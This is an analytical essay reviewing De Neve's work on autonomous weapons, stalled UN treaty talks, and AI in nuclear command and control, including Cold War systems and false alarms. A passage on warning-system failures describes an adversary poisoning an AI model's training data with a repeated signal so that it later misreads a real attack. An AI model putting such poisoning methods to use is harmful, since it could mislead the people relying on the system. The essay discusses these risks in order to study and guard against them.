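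De Neve added that autonomy comes in degrees, with no agreed threshold at which a weapon becomes independent. That is true, but a treaty can regulate what people must do without ranking machines by their autonomy. The International Committee of the Red Cross took this approach in a 2018 statement that he quoted. It said that the law requires those who plan and carry out attacks to make certain judgements, and that ethics requires human intervention and intention in decisions to use force. De Neve first said this confused law with ethics, then decided that the confusion was only apparent and that ethics should inform the law. In May 2021, two months after his study, the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot predict, and restricting the rest.

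He also feared that the talks would speed up the weapons' development, because companies would hurry to normalise the technology before anyone could regulate it. His precedent was the London Naval Conference of 1930, which in his view hardened the European powers' positions and did not prevent war. But the conference did produce a treaty under which Britain, the United States and Japan limited their cruisers, destroyers and submarines for several years. Companies and armed forces also have strong reasons to develop autonomy whether or not diplomats meet, and he gave no example of a weapon that appeared sooner because of negotiations.

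His argument about concealment is stronger. He wrote that under a ban, rival states would hide their programmes or claim that its criteria no longer matched their weapons. The difference between a supervised weapon and an autonomous one may be a software setting, which an inspector could hardly verify. But De Neve acknowledged that states already hide such work in normal times, so a ban would not create the problem. A ban could still deter open sales and make it harder for an army to train its troops with the weapon.

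His legal argument rests on Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. De Neve concluded that autonomous weapons would be subject to the law when they arrived. But each government reviews its own weapons and need not publish the results. The United States and Israel, two of the five countries he listed as opponents of a ban, have not joined the protocol. A review also applies only existing law, so it cannot be used to decide whether states should add a new prohibition.

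De Neve questioned the claim, associated with the roboticist Ronald Arkin, that armed robots free of fear and anger might respect humanitarian law better than soldiers do. He argued that in many wars civilians carry arms and fighters drive ordinary cars, so better sensors would not be enough to tell the two apart.

De Neve wanted to keep drones separate from autonomous weapons, but his most important concession was that it would be blind to ignore the risk of a political slide from one to the other. Drones might become more autonomous step by step until governments let an AI system decide on strikes. To prevent this, he proposed a rule that a human must make a precise decision, based on the circumstances, immediately before each strike. A binding rule in those words would prohibit autonomous weapons as most people define them, so De Neve was closer to the supporters of a ban than the tone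 of his chapter suggests.

In October 2026, the Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer proposed thirty days of negotiations over two years, leading to a draft protocol by 2028, Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Belgium wanted to go faster. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), citing the Guardian, listed it among seven countries that led the push for a binding treaty within a year.

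But the convention's members decide by consensus, and the conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate. Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The members agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument whose legal status remains open. Stanciuc reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described no firm commitment to restrain the weapons. De Neve was right to expect little from the talks. But he had mostly blamed vague concepts and missing technology, whereas a large majority wanted a treaty and the consensus rule let a few states stop it.

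### AI that produces AI

De Neve concluded that AI changes how technologically advanced states fight but not the nature of war. Armies have always looked for better tools, and new methods of fighting have joined the old ones without permanently replacing them. He expected AI to follow the same pattern. However, he thought it very likely that politicians would avoid responsibility by handing decisions to machines and calling the results objective.

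He also insisted that AI owes its existence to the military, and called it a misleading shortcut to credit private companies with the recent advances. He was right that public money paid for much of the basic research. But his account of AI's origins is too simple, because the Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity, funded the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name.

De Neve wrote that nothing about AI could transform war as long as AI did not produce its own AI systems, algorithms or weapons. He believed that this had not happened, and stated in the chapter on autonomous weapons that no AI system could create another. Yet a footnote to his example of the soldier describes Google's AutoML, announced in 2017, as an AI able to generate other AIs, including a vision system better than any designed by people. As written, the two passages contradict each other. The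 best defence of the claim in the chapter is that AutoML searched for network designs within limits that Google's engineers had set, and did not itself decide to build a successor.

That defence is harder to use in 2026. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, says they write much of its code. People at Anthropic still choose the goals and pay for the computers, so AI does not yet produce AI entirely by itself, but De Neve's condition is at least partly met.

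The use of weapons designed by AI does not by itself show that war has changed its nature. At the start of the study, De Neve adopted the French general André Beaufre's idea of war as a contest between wills, and in the English summary he noted that some people already wondered whether those wills would remain human. By that definition, what matters is who or what decides to fight, regardless of who or what built the machine. A government that uses a weapon designed by AI is still imposing its own will on an enemy. If it let a system decide when to attack and when to stop, the contest would no longer be wholly between human wills, even if people had built the entire system.

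## Artificial intelligence in nuclear command

In June 2025 the *Revue militaire belge* published De Neve's main article on AI in nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and machines that detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and transmit the order. In *Guerre, paix et algorithmes*, De Neve (2025) asked how far AI could enter that system before people lost control of it, and how this would affect relations between nuclear powers. He took much of the history from the third chapter of his 2021 study. He argued that Belgium has a stake in the question because it takes part in NATO's nuclear deterrence and hosts installations that are part of it.

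### Hyperwar and the time to decide

De Neve began the 2021 study with "hyperwar", an idea that the retired American general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain proposed in 2017. In a hyperwar, networked sensors and AI systems would observe, decide and strike so fast that people would no longer take part. Allen and Husain called this a collapse of decision windows. De Neve listed the four features they expected: command spread across many machines, near-perfect coordination of forces, simpler logistics, and weapons that can switch missions at once. The side with the most autonomous decision systems would tend to win.

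The extreme case is a "flash war", in which each side's systems would react to the other's without the pauses that troop movements normally allow. In 2021 De Neve correctly traced the term to the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped take nearly 1,000 points off the Dow Jones index in about 36 minutes, but in 2025 he called it an anglicised version of Blitzkrieg. He also wrote in 2021 that such a war would involve only cyber systems, because there would be no time to use physical weapons. On that description, the nuclear danger would come afterwards, if leaders found their warning satellites disabled and took this for the start of a nuclear attack.

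The flash crash ended after an automatic five-second halt in the futures market, but two hostile states have no higher authority that could impose such a halt on both.

Researchers still count speed among the risks of AI in the nuclear domain, as Horowitz (2026) noted in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. But according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, leaders may have only minutes to decide if they mean to launch on warning, before enemy missiles land, but days or weeks in other situations. AI could even give them more time, because faster processing of sensor data leaves people longer to decide, as De Neve pointed out in 2021. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, argued that AI in early warning could help prevent escalation if governments understood the risks better.

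### Perimetr, ERCS and SAPE

De Neve used the Cold War to show that the temptation to automate is old. The Soviet Union put Perimetr, nicknamed the "Dead Hand", into service in 1985 to guarantee retaliation even if a first strike killed its leaders. The system's sensors were designed to detect blast pressure, radiation, earth tremors and silence on military radio channels. A command rocket would then broadcast the launch order to the surviving silos.

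De Neve contradicted himself on whether Perimetr needed a human decision to launch missiles. He first wrote that it could launch them fully automatically unless it detected a human signal to stop. Two pages later he wrote that it depended on an initial human decision and was meant to ensure continuity, not to replace human judgement.

The second version is closer to what specialists have found. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Pairing AI and Nukes Will Lead to Our Autonomous Doomsday*, drawing on David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), reports that Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic system in the early 1980s. By Hoffman's account, the system they built had to be switched on in a crisis and left the launch to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimetr exists and works, but its capabilities are unknown, according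 to Johnson's *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*.

De Neve was wrong to call the American Emergency Rocket Communications System (ERCS) equivalent to Perimetr. ERCS carried a radio transmitter in place of the warhead on a Minuteman II missile, so that orders could still reach the nuclear forces if other communications failed. It was comparable only to Perimetr's command rocket. ERCS had no sensors to detect an attack and no logic for choosing a response. People decided on the message and launched the rocket, and the crews who received the message still had to act on it.

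The Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment (SAPE) of the late 1980s was closer to modern AI. It used an expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists, to turn reconnaissance data into plans for attacking Soviet mobile missile launchers. Piloted B-2 bombers were to carry out the plans, and the system had no control over weapons. Such an arrangement can still reduce the role of human judgement without anyone choosing to give it up, because a crew can refuse a mission but cannot re-examine the data behind the target from the cockpit.

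### Three false alarms

De Neve relied on John Borrie's chapter in Boulanin's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019) for the false alarms. In November 1979, a training exercise loaded by mistake into a computer at the North American air defence command looked like a mass Soviet attack. Operators checked the radars, which showed nothing. They were applying "dual phenomenology", the rule that two independent systems must confirm an alert. De Neve added that the Soviet side did not always apply this rule.

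In June 1980 Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a call at night reporting that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. He was about to wake Carter and urge retaliation when a third call cancelled the alarm, which had come from a faulty chip worth about a dollar.

In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, broke procedure by refusing to confirm the alert. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches.

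De Neve concluded that human judgement is indispensable. Only the 1983 case strongly supports that conclusion, because Petrov used knowledge that was not in the sensor data. In 1979 a second sensor showed that the alarm was false. In 1980 Brzezinski was leaning towards retaliation, and he stopped because other people had found the error in time. These two cases are better arguments for independent checks than for relying on a leader's judgement.

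### How a warning system could fail

Independent checks make warnings of an attack much more reliable. Suppose, using invented figures, that a warning system gives a false alarm on one in 10,000 days without an attack and detects 99 per cent of real attacks, and that an attack comes on one day in a million. Only about one alarm in a hundred will be real. If a second, independent system with the same error rates must agree, about 99 in a hundred joint alarms will be real. But if a single AI model merges the satellite and radar data into one score, a flaw in the model distorts both, and most of the benefit of independent checks is lost.

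De Neve expected several such flaws. The first is overfitting, in which a model learns the accidental details of its training data so closely that it handles new cases badly. For example, if a rival moved its mobile launchers every September for an exercise, a system trained on twenty years of the rival's peacetime activity may learn that September movements are harmless and miss an attack prepared under cover of the exercise.

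He contrasted this with what he called "over-objectification", reading a crisis into ordinary signals. For example, the system might report preparations for war because a submarine leaves port early, a general cancels a trip and a radio network goes quiet for repairs. Overfitting can cause both errors, though De Neve presented them as opposites. The same system might raise the alarm simply because the exercise had moved to October.

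An adversary could also cause errors deliberately by poisoning the training data. It might send a particular radio signal before each missile test for years, until the system treated the signal as proof of a test, and then send the same signal before a real attack. De Neve stressed that poisoning distorts the model itself, so the damage lasts. The poisoning is hard to detect because the model is opaque. The duty officer sees a low threat score but not the reasons for it, and may have no cause to suspect an error.

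As evidence, De Neve described wargames with senior officials from NATO countries in which fabricated videos and statements misled an AI command system. In some, he wrote, someone had already altered the training data. His only reference is a 2019 article in the journal *Survival* by "Matthew Fitzpatrick", who is almost certainly Mark Fitzpatrick, a non-proliferation specialist at the institute that edits the journal. De Neve gave no date, place or organiser for the exercises, so his account is weak evidence that anyone has deceived a real command system in this way. Wargame organisers often write the machine's mistakes into the scenario, which tests the players' reactions rather than the software.

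The risk does not depend on that reference. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), based on interviews, panels and a table-top exercise, found that poisoned data could paralyse decision-makers or cause accidental escalation. An attacker can gain even by changing a little data, because people who know some of their data may be false begin to doubt the rest.

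### An American "dead hand"

In August 2019 the analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States build a "dead hand" of its own. They argued that new Russian weapons were leaving American leaders too little time to respond. De Neve estimated that leaders would have about 30 minutes to respond to a land-based intercontinental missile and 15 to one fired from a submarine, and he thought some newer weapons could cut this to five.

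Lowther and McGiffin saw three conventional options. The United States could invest in forces able to survive a first strike, improve its surveillance so that it could strike first, or station weapons close to its rivals to push them into negotiating. They preferred a fourth, an AI system that would detect an attack, decide on the reply and direct the forces according to responses chosen in advance. This would go further than Perimetr as Hoffman described it, since no duty officers would be involved between the warning and the launch. Within a month of their proposal, O'Brien (2019) argued in *Whither Skynet?* that the idea should remain a dead issue.

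De Neve shared the concerns of Michael Klare, who wrote the Arms Control Association's *‘Skynet’ Revisited*. Hiroshima and Nagasaki are the only real cases of nuclear use to train on, so a system would have to learn from simulations and wargames and would inherit their assumptions. This objection is much stronger against a system that chooses a response than against one that detects launches, because missile tests and space flights provide plenty of real launch data. A language model can now play out a nuclear crisis without special training, but nobody can compare its choices with what would happen in a real one.

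His other objection was that leaders might trust the machine too much. He cited Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn's 2018 RAND study on people's tendency to treat an AI as their equal, and Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience to authority. An operator who regards the system as a legitimate authority may end up obeying it automatically. Johnson notes that US Army investigators found that excessive trust in automation contributed to Patriot missile crews firing on friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003.

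Players in the Institute for Security and Technology's 2023 exercise, by contrast, discounted the AI's advice. The two findings are compatible, since Johnson reports that people are slow to trust an algorithm but trust it more as it proves reliable, sometimes even when evidence shows that it is wrong. A short exercise with an unfamiliar system would show only the early distrust. A warning system that had worked well for ten years would be more dangerous in this respect, because its operators would have lost the habit of checking it.

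### Hidden forces and fear of a first strike

AI used outside the command chain could also unsettle deterrence. In 2021 De Neve argued that a country's ability to strike back depends on hiding its submarines and mobile launchers. If AI could find them in satellite images and ocean data, the country might fear a disarming first strike and put its forces on higher alert. He thought this could happen even if only one side had the technology, citing China's fear of the United States as his example.

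His evidence was a 2017 experiment at the University of Missouri. A network trained on about 2,200 satellite images located Chinese air defence sites in 42 minutes with about 90 per cent accuracy, a task that would have taken an analyst about 60 hours. But fixed sites are much easier to find than a submarine or a moving launcher, and the network had trouble with camouflage. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* offers some evidence against his expectation about rivals. In randomised crisis games in 2023, the level of AI had no observable effect on players' strategy. But those games tested AI across a rival's whole security apparatus, and players might behave differently if they learned that the rival could track every submarine.

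De Neve was less worried that a state would attack a rival to stop it building a superintelligence. Such a system might exist without any outward sign, so other states would probably not know when to strike. He noted that the same uncertainty would make it harder to agree on rules.

### Why doctrine has changed little

To balance these dangers, De Neve summarised four points that the French researcher Benjamin Hautecouverture drew in 2019 from the history of nuclear automation. First, advances in automation had not transformed nuclear strategy. Second, military staffs studied the subject largely to understand what the other side was building, and two sides could see the same system differently. Moscow thought Perimetr stabilising because no leader would have to decide in a panic, whereas the West found it opaque and dangerous. Third, technical failures repeatedly led armed forces back to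 human control and duplicate checks. Fourth, concern for safety and responsibility made them cautious about adding new weaknesses to their nuclear forces.

This history is only partly reassuring. If armed forces kept people in control partly because the machines were poor, they will have one less reason to do so as the machines improve.

De Neve concluded that AI's effect will depend on the legal, doctrinal and cultural framework in which each power uses it, and that AI is not a strategic break in itself. His best illustration is Lora Saalman's comparison of American and Chinese fears, which he reported in the 2021 study. American planners worry most about a false alarm that triggers retaliation, while Chinese planners worry most about missing a real attack. Both could buy the same warning software and set it differently, with the Chinese accepting more false alarms. But doctrine cannot cancel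 every technical effect. If AI made submarines easy to find, their owners would be vulnerable whatever their rival's stated intentions.

### Five recommendations

De Neve ended by advising Belgium and the European Union to reaffirm human control of nuclear decisions, both in EU doctrine on dual-use technologies and in NATO's operational rules. Belgium would have to persuade its nuclear-armed allies, and the Union has no nuclear doctrine to amend. His wording is also too loose, because he would accept a person either "in the loop", who must approve an action, or "on the loop", who can stop it. The second arrangement would allow a system that launches unless somebody intervenes, which is how he first described Perimetr.

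He also proposed European standards for the explainability and robustness of military AI, especially in command, targeting and early warning. The EU's AI Act exempts military systems, so defence ministries would have to agree on these standards separately. They would also have to let examiners inspect secret software. His third proposal was stronger protection against data poisoning, manipulation and bias, supported by a research programme under the European Defence Fund. This would require money, reliable records of the training data's origins, and specialists who can test a system by attacking it.

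The fourth was a permanent European body on AI and deterrence, where civilian and military experts, ethicists and engineers would try to foresee the effects of automation. It would be fairly easy to set up, but it could say little about actual nuclear systems unless France, the EU's only nuclear power, shared information.

Lastly, he wanted Belgium to press for an international code of conduct on AI in sensitive strategic systems, through the United Nations, the convention on conventional weapons and the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. A voluntary code would not need ratification, but the convention and the Conference work by consensus, so a single nuclear power could block it there.

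### What nuclear states have promised

Several nuclear states had accepted the principle of human control before De Neve's article appeared. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference that they would keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The United States made a similar commitment in its Nuclear Posture Review that year. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea were party to neither joint statement.

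The 2022 text covers the information that leads to a decision, while the 2024 American-Chinese statement mentions only the decision. Klare worried that people might keep the authority to launch while machines did most of the assessment. A president who had five minutes to decide and a single threat score from an AI system would satisfy the 2024 statement, but would have little basis for judging whether the score was wrong.

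Neither text deals with AI outside the command chain. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) also assess the risks AI poses to a country's ability to strike back and the risks from non-nuclear weapons that use AI. A government that leaves every launch decision to humans could still frighten a rival by using AI to track the rival's submarines.
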